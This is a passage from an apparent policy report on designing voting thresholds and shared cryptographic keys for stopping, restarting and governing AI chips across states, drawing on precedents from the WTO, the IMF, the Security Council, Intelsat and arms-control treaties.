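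None of these measures helps against a government that has its key but refuses to use it. To avoid blame, such a government might pretend to have lost the key. Frequent tests would make that claim harder to believe, since the government would have recently shown that its key worked.

### The case for requiring everyone's consent

The main argument for unanimity is that great powers may not join a system in which the others can outvote them. Losing one of them would seriously weaken the system. Scher and colleagues, whose proposed agreement gives both the United States and China a veto, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

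The cases partly support this argument. Andrabi pointed out that the Conference on Disarmament includes every state with significant military power. The arrangements that avoid vetoes are missing major powers. The United States has not joined the substitute for WTO appeals, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. But vetoes only kept states as members. Russia stayed in the Security Council and ended the investigations, and the nuclear powers stayed in a Conference that produces no treaties.

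Trade also provides examples of great powers accepting binding decisions without a veto over each one. The United States joined the WTO even though it could not block a ruling against itself by its vote alone, and China has joined an arrangement under which it can lose an appeal. However, the stakes in a trade dispute are much lower than in a shutdown of a country's most advanced AI, and the United States kept a veto over the appointment of judges, which was enough to disable the appeals system.

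A second argument for unanimity is that it makes orders more legitimate. If the United States, China and every other key-holder signed a shutdown order, its target could hardly dismiss it as the work of a hostile alliance. A target can easily make that charge against a smaller group, as North Korea did against the eleven-state monitoring team. But unanimous approval did not protect the UN panel, which Russia had supported for years before calling it a weapon. Unanimity also does not make other states accept a veto, which can damage an institution's reputation, as 102 failed requests from most of the WTO's members suggest.

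The last argument for a veto is that a decision against a major power may be unenforceable anyway, so the veto does little harm. American reports to the WTO offer some evidence for this. In April 2026 the United States submitted a status report on a 2001 ruling about Japanese steel. It was the 269th addendum to the original document, and part of the ruling still awaited action by Congress. But the ruling had led the United States to change how it calculated the duties in question, and in another case it had revoked its duties on Korean washing machines. Great powers often comply slowly or partly, which is still better than a veto that prevents the ruling.

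The difficulty of enforcing decisions against a state is a much weaker reason to give it a veto over a shared-key system. A great power could delay its response to a WTO ruling for 25 years, but its data centres would stop as soon as they received a valid shutdown order, if the hardware was secure. A state that expected the others to outvote it would have a strong reason to learn how to bypass the controls on its chips before the first order came. If it succeeded, removing its veto would have left only its rivals' chips under control.

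## Defaults and separate thresholds for stopping, restarting and changing the rules

The default is what a system does when the key-holders decide nothing, and a high threshold makes it harder to change. If the default is to keep running, a high threshold protects the owners of the machines from a shutdown. But designers can make machines stop unless enough states allow them to run, and then a high threshold makes a shutdown easier.

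### Commands and permissions

Suppose nine states hold keys with a 7-of-9 threshold. Three states that refuse to sign can keep a data centre running if the signatures are needed to stop it, or shut it down if the signatures are needed to renew its permission to run.

| Rule | Seven signatures | Three refusals | Nobody signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to stop | Stop the system | Keep it running | It keeps running |
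| Permission to run | Keep it running | Stop the system | It stops |

If m of n states must agree, n − m + 1 refusals are enough to block a stop command, which keeps the system running, or to block the renewal of a permission, which stops it. A permission that any three of the nine states can renew is therefore the counterpart of a 7-of-9 stop command, because seven states must refuse renewal before the system stops.

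The two versions still differ when states are absent by accident. Suppose again that each state has an independent 5% chance of being unable to sign. At 7-of-9, too few states can sign about 0.8% of the time. This matters for a stop command only in an emergency, but for a permission it matters at every renewal. If the states had only one chance to sign each time, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be about 3% with quarterly renewals, 10% with monthly ones and 35% with weekly ones. Starting each renewal early would greatly reduce that risk.

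### Two ways to approve an inspection

Two arms control treaties have opposite defaults for inspecting a state suspected of cheating. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Executive Council members vote against it within 12 hours, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The council has 41 members, so cancelling an inspection takes 31 votes, and 11 members can prevent that by abstaining or staying away.

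Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, an inspection can go ahead only if at least 30 members of the Executive Council vote for it within 96 hours of the request (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). The council is to have 51 members, so 22 could prevent an inspection by not voting for it. If 25 council members sided with the suspected state, they could block a test-ban inspection but not cancel a chemical weapons one.

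Neither treaty lets the accuser or the accused vote. If both sat on the test-ban council, only 49 members could vote and 20 would be enough to block.

The test-ban treaty also changes the default as an inspection proceeds:

| Decision | If the council does not decide | Votes needed to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Start an inspection | No inspection | 30 in favour |
| Continue after the inspectors' first progress report | The inspection continues | 26 against |
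| Allow drilling | No drilling | 26 in favour |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | The inspection ends | 26 in favour |
| End it early, as the inspectors recommend | The inspection ends | 34 against |

Starting an inspection is difficult, but once inspectors have arrived, the suspected state's supporters need a majority of the whole council to end the inspection. If the inspectors recommend ending it, the state's opponents need two-thirds to continue it. The inspectors' judgement therefore carries considerable weight, but the council can still overrule them.

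Both treaties allow penalties meant to discourage false accusations. The chemical weapons council can consider making a state that abuses its right to request an inspection pay some of the cost. The test-ban treaty lets its council suspend such a state's right to request inspections or to serve on the council.

There is little evidence of how either voting rule works in practice. No government has requested a challenge inspection, and the test-ban treaty is not in force. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one instead of bombing Syrian sites in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma. Governments may be unwilling to use a measure even when the default makes it hard to block.

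### Reverse consensus at the WTO

Under the trade system that preceded the WTO, a ruling took effect only if every government agreed, so the losing side could block it. The WTO reversed this default in 1995, and its members now adopt a ruling unless they all agree to reject it, a rule known as reverse consensus. The winner can save the ruling by itself and has no reason to reject it. Reverse consensus also applies to setting up a panel to hear a case and to authorising retaliation against a state that ignores a ruling.

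However, members did not apply reverse consensus to appointing appeal judges, so the United States could disable the Appellate Body. A reversed default protects only the steps it covers, and a state that wants to obstruct the process will look for a step that still needs its agreement.

### The Iran snapback

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal used a reversed default to get around vetoes in the UN Security Council. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, but Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran broke the agreement.

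Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect, solved this with a mechanism called "snapback". The seven states in the deal were Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Any one of them could notify the Council that it believed another was seriously failing to meet its commitments (Galbraith 2015, *Ending Security Council Resolutions*). The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a new resolution to keep the relief in place.

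The sanctions returned if the Council did nothing, so Russia could not stop them by using its veto or refusing to hold a vote. It needed the Council to pass a resolution continuing the relief, which required nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France. Any of those three states could therefore bring the sanctions back alone by complaining and then vetoing that resolution.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, according to the draft resolution reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that on 19 September only four of the 15 members voted to keep the relief, nine voted against and two abstained. The resolution would have failed even without a veto. Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months. Their proposal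 failed by the same margin on 26 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, and the sanctions returned the next day.

The Europeans had a strong reason to act when they did. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and with it the power to restore the sanctions. After that, the Western governments would have needed a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Britain said it had offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

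Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned. They argue that the United States lost the right to use the mechanism when it left the deal in 2018 and that the Europeans lost it by breaking their own commitments, as the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports. A letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) also argued that governments first had to exhaust the deal's own dispute procedure. Russia and China therefore consider the notification invalid and say the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired. Britain answers that the resolution required only a notification from a participating state that believed there was significant non-performance. The wording Galbraith quotes supports Britain on that point but does not settle whether a state that has broken the deal can still complain.

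The Council's later disputes show the same weakness seen at the WTO. The sanctions returned without a vote, but monitoring them required further agreement. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the sanctions committee still had no head in September 2026 and could not work. Diplomats said that Russia and China had rejected all eight candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September, the two countries vetoed a proposal to extend the panel's mandate that had 11 votes in favour. The mandate was due to end nine days later, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

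AI chips could apply a snapback more reliably than governments apply sanctions. They could check that an authorised state had signed a complaint and that 30 days had passed without enough signatures to cancel it. But they could not check whether the complaining state had itself broken the agreement, so they would restore the restrictions even if an objection like Russia's was correct. Who can start a snapback would therefore matter even more than it did for Iran. Galbraith thinks letting one state trigger snapback was worth accepting to get the Iran deal, but she recommends higher thresholds in most other cases and mentions two permanent members or a majority of the Council as options.

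### Permissions that expire

Rules with an expiry date, as in the FlexHEG design, let chips run only until that date, because chips without valid rules lock down. Suppose nine states need seven signatures to approve new rules and have no other way to extend the old ones. Any three states could then shut down every chip in the system by refusing to sign.

The three would normally suffer too, which limits their power to threaten the others. But they might have few AI chips, or have found a way around the controls on the chips they have. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state with such a method could increase its advantage by refusing to sign updates, so that only its rivals' chips lock.

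If five of the nine states can extend the old rules, three states can no longer cause a shutdown, but they can still block new rules and have less reason to compromise. If they like the old rules, they can refuse any change while the other six keep everyone's chips running. Five states that wanted stricter rules could put pressure on the three by refusing to extend the old ones. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such leverage as a way to get greater safety or fairer sharing of AI's benefits.

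The extension also makes secret double signing possible. If seven states approve stricter rules and five secretly extend the old ones, the two documents carry 12 signatures from nine states, so at least three states must have signed both. A higher threshold for extensions would require more double signers but make a shutdown easier:

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Refusals that cause a lockdown | Fewest states that must sign both documents |
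|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 |

The last two columns always add up to eight, one more than the number of signatures needed for new rules. Requiring all nine signatures would raise the total to ten, but would also give every state a veto over new rules.

Other measures can help without changing the thresholds. Chips could report which rules they are running, although Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could claim some chips were lost in transit and move them to a secret site. Shorter extensions would make cheating harder to sustain because the double signers would have to sign more often. However, honest states would also have to meet more deadlines.

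The most useful change may be to make expiry less drastic. Chips could fall back to a permanent set of basic rules, rather than lock completely, and these rules would allow small computations and existing AI services but not the development of more advanced models. A refusal to sign would then interrupt research without shutting down a hospital's software. Aarne and Petrie think such a fallback might make a separate extension rule unnecessary, but they expect it to be very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

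### A schedule for nine key-holders

A three-day pause does far less harm than replacing a state on the list of key-holders, so it should need fewer signatures. The example schedule below assumes nine states. Four form a bloc that might misuse any power it can get, three are sheltering a dangerous project and refuse to sign anything that would restrict it, and two are independent.

| Action | Signatures needed | If too few states sign | Can the bloc of four act alone? | Can the bloc of three block it? |
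|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a site for 72 hours | 3 | It keeps running | Yes | No |
| Stop a site for 90 days | 6 | It restarts after any 72-hour stop | No | No |
| Restart a site early | 6 | The current stop runs its course | No | No |
| Extend the current rules | 5 | Chips fall back to basic rules | No | No |
| Change the rules | 7 | The current rules remain if extended | No | Yes |
| Replace a key-holder | 7 of the other 8 | The key-holders stay the same | No | Yes |

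The threshold for a temporary stop is low because the order may have to go out within minutes. If three states refuse and another three can't be reached in time, only three are left to sign. But a threshold this low also means that either the bloc of four or the bloc of three can wrongly stop a site on its own. The order should therefore halt only the training of the most advanced models and leave existing services running.

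During the 72 hours, the other states can examine the evidence and decide whether to extend the stop. A further safeguard, drawing on the test-ban treaty, is to end a stop early if inspectors find no danger, unless six states sign to continue it. In that case, inspectors should remain in office until their successors start work, so that no state can empty the inspectorate by blocking appointments.

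A long stop also ends after 90 days unless six states renew it. If it instead lasted until six states signed a restart, any four could make it permanent by refusing to sign. With an expiry date, those four need two more states to continue it. The drawback is that six states have to keep renewing the stop for as long as a project remains dangerous, or find a seventh and change the rules.

Changes to the rules need more agreement because wrongly loosening them can cause irreversible harm. Each change should apply to every device and take effect only after a public delay, so that states can discover errors or hidden exemptions. A stop should take effect at once. Galbraith warns that a notice period can produce a rush, for example if countries about to lose permission to use force step up their attacks. The owner of a dangerous model might similarly use a delay before a stop to copy it elsewhere.

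Routine technical fixes might need a different default. Under the test-ban treaty, a technical change counts as approved if the treaty's council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, a conference of all members decides. Members therefore cannot hold up a minor correction by failing to respond. But the bloc of three could object to a fix that closed a loophole it was using, and that fix would still need seven signatures.

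Replacing a key-holder must take at least as many signatures as changing the rules. If six states could replace a key-holder, they could remove an opponent, install a friendly state and then have the seven signatures needed to change the rules. The drawback is that two allies can protect a key-holder that the other six want to remove, since seven of the other eight must agree.

A single key divided by Shamir's method has only one threshold. To support different thresholds, the chips could recognise a separate shared key for each action, or they could store the nine states' individual public keys and count valid signatures. Counting signatures makes replacing a state simpler, because the chips can delete one state's key and add another. With a shared key, issuing new shares would not be enough, because former holders might have kept their old shares, and enough old shares could still be used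 to rebuild the key.

The schedule's weakest point is the extension of the current rules. If seven states approve stricter rules, at least one of them must belong to the bloc of three, and the other two members of that bloc may be the only states that have not signed. One of those two could secretly join the bloc of four in extending the old rules, which takes five signatures. Raising the extension threshold to six would not prevent this, because both could join. At seven, they would also need an independent state, but any three states could then force the chips back to basic rules by refusing to sign an extension.

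### Repeated temporary stops

If nothing limited the number of temporary stops, three members of the aligned bloc could sign a new 72-hour order whenever the last one expired. They could keep a rival's site closed indefinitely without getting the six signatures required for a long stop.

The chips could accept at most one temporary stop per site in any 30 days. No site would then be stopped for more than a tenth of the time, or about 36 days a year. But a bloc could stop one site after another, which might repeatedly interrupt a training run spread across several sites, so the limit should apply to all of a country's sites together.

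A limit on each signer would be tighter. If each state could sign only two temporary stops a year, the bloc of four would have eight signatures, enough for two stops, or six days. However, the owner of a dangerous project might provoke false alarms until its opponents had used up their signatures. Returning signatures when inspectors confirm the danger would help limit abuse without punishing states that were right, but states that were honestly mistaken would still lose theirs.

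Such a limit is more dependable than punishing abuse afterwards. States could suspend an abuser's right to sign, just as the test-ban treaty lets them suspend the right to request inspections, but they would need to vote on it. If suspension required six votes, the bloc of four could prevent it.

Any limit on repeated stops also protects a truly dangerous project. After a temporary stop ends, the states might have to wait 27 days to order another, so they need to agree on a long stop within the first 72 hours. If three states refused, all the other six would have to sign. If each of the six had a 5% chance of being unable to sign, the attempt would fail 26% of the time. Three days should be long enough to reach almost everyone, and with a 1% chance of absence the failure rate falls to 6%. With a 5% chance of absence, lowering the threshold to 5 would cut the failure rate from 26% to about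 3%, but the aligned bloc would then need to win over only one outsider instead of two.

The schedule would fail if the blocs were larger. Suppose the nine states were the founders in Forethought's proposal, divided into the Five Eyes bloc of five and the chip-supply bloc of four. The four could block a long stop by refusing to sign it, leaving the five with only occasional 72-hour stops. The five could extend the current rules alone, or refuse to extend them and force the chips back to basic rules. Raising the extension threshold to 6 would prevent the five from extending the rules alone, but it would let the four force the chips back to basic rules too.

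## Weighted votes and compound majorities

An m-of-n threshold counts each state equally, but many international bodies give members different numbers of votes or require a compound majority, meaning two or more separate majorities at once. States could build either kind of rule into shared keys. They would first have to work out how much power the rule gives each member, because a state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power.

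### From votes to power

Suppose states A, B, C and D have 40, 25, 20 and 15 votes, and that an order needs more than half of the 100. A can pass an order with any one of the others, and B, C and D can pass one together. B has ten more votes than D but no more power, because each is useful in the same situations.

The Banzhaf index measures this. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calls a member critical if a winning coalition would lose without it. The index is the number of coalitions to which a member is critical, divided by the total of these numbers for all members. This table lists the critical members of each coalition under a simple majority and under a two-thirds rule, which needs 67 votes:

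| Coalition | Votes | Critical members, simple majority | Critical members, two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 65 | A, B | Loses |
| A, C | 60 | A, C | Loses |
| A, D | 55 | A, D | Loses |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D | Loses |
| A, B, C | 85 | A | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 80 | A | A, B, D |
| A, C, D | 75 | A | A, C, D |
| All four | 100 | None | A |

Under a simple majority, A is critical six times and each of the others twice. A's index is 6/12, or 50%, and the others have about 17% each. Under the two-thirds rule, A is critical four times and the others twice each, which gives A 40% and the others 20% each. A's index falls even though A gains a veto, because fewer coalitions can win and those that do need their smaller members more. The index therefore measures how members share the power to decide, but it can fail to show that one of them has a veto.

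Suppose that A has 52 of the 100 votes, the share that Forethought would give the United States in its proposed joint AGI project. Under a simple majority, a coalition wins if and only if it includes A. So A's index is 100%, and the other states have no power, although they hold 48% of the votes.

Under weighted voting, a member can have votes that never affect the outcome. Petróczy gives the example of Luxembourg in the early Council of what is now the European Union. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, and a decision needed 12 of the 17. Because the other five members all had even numbers of votes, those in favour could never total exactly 11 without Luxembourg, which was the only total at which its vote would have changed the result.

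The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is a serious limitation when states act in blocs. If B, C and D always vote together, their 60 votes give them complete control under a simple majority, although the index gives A half the power. Under the two-thirds rule, neither A nor the bloc can act without the other.

### The IMF's 85% rule

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble and has 191 members. Each member's votes depend mainly on its quota, the sum it contributes, which roughly follows the size of its economy. Most decisions need half of the votes, but some need 70% or 85%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*.

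When a decision needs 85% of the votes, any group with more than 15% can block it. The United States has 16.49%, so the other members cannot change the institution without its agreement, even if they all vote together. In the 1970s, as the American share fell towards 20%, members raised the highest threshold from 80% to 85%, which preserved the American veto.

Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index for all the members. These are some of the results:

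| Measure | United States | Japan | China | Germany | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 5.31% | 2.63% |
| Index at 50% | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 4.84% | 2.43% |
| Index at 85% | 2.91% | 2.91% | 2.91% | 2.91% | 2.73% |

At a 50% threshold, the United States has far more power than its share of the votes. At 85%, its power index is the same as Germany's, although only the United States can block a decision alone. Most coalitions that reach 85% barely do so and would also fail without Germany.

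A higher threshold also makes decisions harder to pass. About half of all coalitions can pass a decision at 50%, but only 26% can at 58% and 20% at 60%. Petróczy finds that power matches votes most closely at 58% or 60%, depending on the measure, and notes that members can usually change a threshold more easily than the voting weights. Setting the threshold at one of these levels would be a reasonable way to make a power index match agreed weights, but it would remove the veto that the United States most wants to keep.

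Blocs can gain a veto without any change to the rules. On Petróczy's figures, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have about 14.2% of the votes, just too few to block a major decision. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates had joined their BRICS group by early 2025, and the ten together have about 16.9%, which is enough. Germany, France, Britain and Italy together also have enough, with 16.4%.

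Studies that allow for blocs reach different conclusions about who has power in the IMF. According to Petróczy's review, Strand and Rapkin found that the United States remained dominant under nearly every grouping, although a united Europe could rival it. Aleskerov and colleagues estimated which countries would prefer to work together, and found that a group led by the Netherlands had more power than the United States when decisions needed 85% of the votes. Because the results depend so much on the assumed alliances, a designer should calculate voting power for several sets of blocs.

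### Two majorities in the EU Council

Ministers from the 27 member states pass about 80% of EU laws by a double majority in the Council of the EU. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, at least 55% of the states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The first requirement stops a few large states from making laws for everyone, and the second stops many small states from outvoting the large ones.

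With only these two tests, Germany, France and Italy could block any law, since they have nearly half of the population. A further rule therefore requires at least four states to form a blocking minority, regardless of their population. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) explain that the rule was meant to make it harder for large states to block proposals together. But the three need only one more state, even one as small as Malta, and could offer it a good deal in return for its vote.

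The Council needs more votes when a proposal does not come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief. At least 72% of the states (20 of 27) must then agree, and they must still represent at least 65% of the population. An AI enforcement body could similarly require fewer signatures for an order that its inspectors had recommended.

A change of rule can weaken one bloc much more than others. In 2014, the EU replaced fixed voting weights with the double majority. The campaign group Transport & Environment found that under the old system, Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia together held 58 of the 92 votes needed to block a law, almost two-thirds. Under the new rule, they had 64 million of the 179 million people needed, just over a third. Poland lobbied for some protection against this loss and won a clause that let states with about 19% of the EU's population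 suspend a decision while the members looked for a compromise, although a simple majority could end the delay.

### Vetoes and chambers

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive decision of the Security Council needs nine of the 15 votes and no opposing vote from any of the five permanent members. The veto protects each permanent member from an alliance of the others. The nine-vote requirement restrains the permanent members as a group, since they need at least four elected members to pass anything, and seven elected members can block them.

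If every Council member votes yes or no, a permanent member is critical when the other four and at least four of the ten elected members agree, which can happen in 848 ways. An elected member is critical only when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members agree, which can happen in 84 ways. The total is 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080, so each permanent member has 16.7% of the power on the Banzhaf index and each elected member has 1.7%.

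Kuziemko and Werker cite a figure below 0.2% for an elected member. That matches the Shapley–Shubik index, which considers every order in which members could join a coalition and counts how often each member's arrival makes it a winning one. Two standard measures therefore differ by a factor of about nine. Permanent members have much more power by both measures, but neither is precise enough to settle what a seat is worth.

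The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, gives groups of states a veto. Its 36-member council includes four major consumers or importers of the minerals, four major exporters of them, and four large investors in seabed mining. Each of these groups forms a "chamber", and the developing countries among the other members form a fourth. If the council cannot reach consensus, a substantive decision generally needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and it fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three of the four investors can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support.

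A 1994 agreement introduced the chambers because industrial states would not accept a council in which developing countries could outvote them. It also reversed the default for mining plans, so the council approves any plan the Authority's expert commission recommends unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in each chamber, reject it. Two of the four investors can therefore prevent a rejection by supporting the plan. As a result, the chambers make it hard both to pass a new restriction and to stop a recommended mine.

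The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects mainly in developing countries, balances donors against recipients. If its council cannot reach consensus and holds a formal vote, a decision needs the support of both 60% of the member countries and countries that provide 60% of the contributions. Approving a project therefore takes support from many recipients as well as the main donors, and either side can stop all spending if it stays united.

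### How Intelsat took away the American veto

Intelsat is the model for Forethought's joint AGI project, and its voting rules changed greatly within ten years. According to MacAskill and Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to build a global satellite system. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members could together receive at most 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. MacAskill and Hadshar say this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%, though 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%. Either share would have preserved the United States' veto over important decisions.

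Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members still disagreed after 60 days, the additional share needed for some decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5%, which Canada, Australia and Japan could provide together.

The rule suited the blocs of the time. The European countries negotiated together, and the United States had insisted on including the other three as a counterweight. Europe could delay important decisions but could not permanently block all of them, and the United States always needed some allied support. The rule worked because the three were outside the European bloc. If they had sided with Europe, no decision could have met even the lower requirement.

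The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, was much less favourable to the United States. Its text, in the United Nations treaty series, tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites, and its votes to most kinds of use. No member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other members shared any excess equally. Without unanimity, a substantive decision could pass in either of two ways:

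- At least four board members with two-thirds of the votes supported it.
- All but three of the board members supported it, however many votes they had.

The second way removed the American veto. The United States had 40% of the votes, enough to block a decision under the first way, but the rest of the board could still pass it under the second. The United States needed three partners to block both, which has nearly the same effect as the EU's four-state rule.

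Forethought's main design also combines votes with a count of states, but it requires both majorities for major decisions, which gives the United States a veto. If an alternative rule like Intelsat's let any six of the nine founders decide, the United States would lose its veto. The four chip-supply states and two others could then overrule it, so it would probably object.

The American share later fell far below the cap as other countries used the satellites more. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported in the 1990s that the American member, Comsat, held 19%, still the largest share. Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* reports a rise of about two points in another year.

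MacAskill and Hadshar think the United States accepted less influence later in return for control over important early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. They suggest a similar bargain might work for AI, but that the United States may be less willing to make it if its lead is growing. Its partners should be cautious too, because a country with temporary control of a very powerful AI might never have to give it back. The risk was smaller with a satellite company, where a country with temporary control could choose the technology.

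### Turning weights into shares

Shamir's method can represent a state's weight by giving that state several shares. The four states in the first example can reproduce their voting rule with five shares instead of 100. If A has two shares and the others have one each, a threshold of 3 allows exactly the coalitions that win under a simple majority, and a threshold of 4 reproduces the two-thirds rule.

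Weighted shares can also reproduce the Security Council's voting rule if an abstention counts as a refusal. Each permanent member could hold seven of 45 shares and each elected member one, with a threshold of 39. The five permanent members have 35 shares and need four elected members to reach the threshold. If any permanent member refuses, the other 14 members have only 38 shares.

The IMF's members have about five million votes, far too many to create a share for each one. Swiper (Tonkikh and Freitas) gives a method for replacing large weights with a small number of whole shares. If no group with less than a third of the votes may have half of the shares, the method needs at most 4/3 as many shares as there are members, so 255 would be enough for the IMF. Lowering the limit from half of the shares to three-eighths could raise the number to 1,019.

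The main drawback is less precision. In the first case, a rule requiring more than half of the shares always allows a group with more than two-thirds of the votes to act, and never allows one with less than a third. Whether a group between these limits can act depends on the rounding, so the designer has to check how many shares a bloc with 45% of the votes actually has.

Rounding can also leave small members with no shares. Tonkikh and Freitas tested the first limit on Aptos, a blockchain with 104 weighted participants. Their method created only 27 shares, so at least 77 participants received none. This may be acceptable on a blockchain, but a small country would be unlikely to join an enforcement system that gave it no share.

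An enforcement system can avoid rounding if its chips store each state's public key and voting weight, because they could then check the signatures and add up the exact weights. This would not work for encrypted model weights that anyone might copy, because the decryption key itself has to be split to keep the model secret. Tonkikh and Freitas list methods that restore an exact threshold of one half for split keys, but these require many additional messages between the participants.

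### Nested keys and separate keys

Benaloh and Leichter proved that weights cannot produce every access structure. For example, they cannot produce a rule that at least two of three blocs must agree when one bloc has five states and the others have two each. Suppose that a bloc agrees only when all its members sign. The bloc of five can act with either pair, so the shares in these two groups add up to at least twice the threshold. If one member of the first pair trades places with one member of the second, the total is unchanged, so at least one of the new groups still reaches the threshold. But each new group contains only one complete bloc, so the rule does not allow either to act.

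Nested sharing solves this by splitting the secret twice. Suppose again that the secret is 11 and all arithmetic is modulo 17. The line q(x) = 11 + 4x gives the three blocs the shares 15, 2 and 6, and any two of these determine the line. Each bloc then splits its share among its members. The first pair could split its 2 into 9 and 10, because 9 + 10 = 19, which is 2 modulo 17. The second pair could split its 6 into 13 and 10. The bloc of five could use another curve to split its 15 so that any three members can recover it.

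When both pairs agree, they recover 2 and 6, the heights of the line at x = 2 and x = 3. The line therefore rises by 4 at each step, and the secret is its height at x = 0, which is 2 − 8 = −6, or 11 modulo 17. The five can recover only 15 and learn nothing about the secret. Each state stores just one number. In principle, a threshold signature can use the same two layers, so that nobody has to assemble the key.

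Binu and Sreekumar describe the general method, which Benaloh and Leichter developed. A designer writes the rule as a formula that uses only "and" and "or". If either of two parties is enough, both receive the same secret. If both must agree, one receives a random number and the other receives the difference between that number and the secret. Repeating these steps can handle any rule in which extra signatures never invalidate an order.

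For a compound majority, the simplest design uses a separate key for each test, and the chips accept an order only when all the required keys have signed it. An alternative route, such as Intelsat's or the EU's, needs another key that can sign alone. The existing rules would look like this:

| Rule | Signatures needed | A small group that could block |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, highest threshold | Members with 85% of the votes | The United States |
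| EU Council | 15 states with 65% of the population, or any 24 states | Four states with more than 35% of the population |
| Security Council | Nine members, including all five permanent ones | One permanent member |
| Seabed Authority | 24 of 36 members, including at least half of each chamber | Three members of a four-seat chamber |
| Global Environment Facility | 60% of members, and members with 60% of contributions | Members with more than 40% of contributions |
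| Intelsat after 1973 | Four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three | Four board members with more than a third of the votes |

Some of these rules become stricter when signatures replace votes. In the Seabed Authority, a chamber blocks a decision only if a majority of its members vote against it. With keys, three missing signatures in a small chamber would have the same effect as three votes against. The EU rule changes less because an abstention already counts as a vote against.

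### When the blocs change

Nested keys make the designer's list of blocs part of the system. If two blocs later become allies, correcting the list requires issuing new shares, and the allies will oppose the change because the old arrangement gives them control. Such an arrangement can last for decades. The permanent members of the UN Security Council are still the main victors of the Second World War, and none can lose its seat without its own consent, because each can veto changes to the UN Charter.

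Rules based on measurable facts are easier to keep up to date. The EU can use new population figures without renegotiating its treaties, and the Seabed Authority elects the members of its interest groups from countries that meet criteria such as how much they invest. But population and trade do not show which governments will act together. Australia and China both export large amounts of minerals, but that would be a poor reason to put them in the same bloc for AI.

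### Disputes over weights

Members have to agree on what the weights measure, and that choice can decide who controls the system. Weighting by population would favour India and China. Weighting by AI chips would give most votes to the countries that most need restraining, and would reward countries for building more data centres. Technical definitions can also make a large difference. MacAskill and Hadshar report that Intelsat's founders counted domestic telephone calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

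Agreed weights are also slow to change. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, far above its 6.08% of IMF votes. China's dissatisfaction was one reason it created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. The most important decisions there need three-quarters of the votes, so China can veto them alone, as the United States can in the IMF.

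The United States is also underrepresented in the IMF relative to the size of its economy, but the Congressional Research Service says this is by choice. The United States has let its share fall to make room for new members and reduce its financial commitment, while keeping its veto. A great power may therefore give up votes fairly easily as long as it keeps enough to block decisions. If the American share in a joint AI project fell from 52% to 40%, the United States could still veto decisions that need two-thirds of the votes.

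Even a widely supported change can stall if it has to pass a second high threshold. The IMF (2023) announced that governors with 92.86% of the votes took part in the ballot that approved a 50% increase in quotas. But no increase could take effect until members with 85% of the quotas had also consented in writing, as the IMF (2025) explained almost two years later. *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (IMF, 2026) shows that the IMF was still dealing with the deadline for consent in May 2026. The increase was the same percentage for every member, so members did not have to settle the harder question of which countries should gain votes from others.

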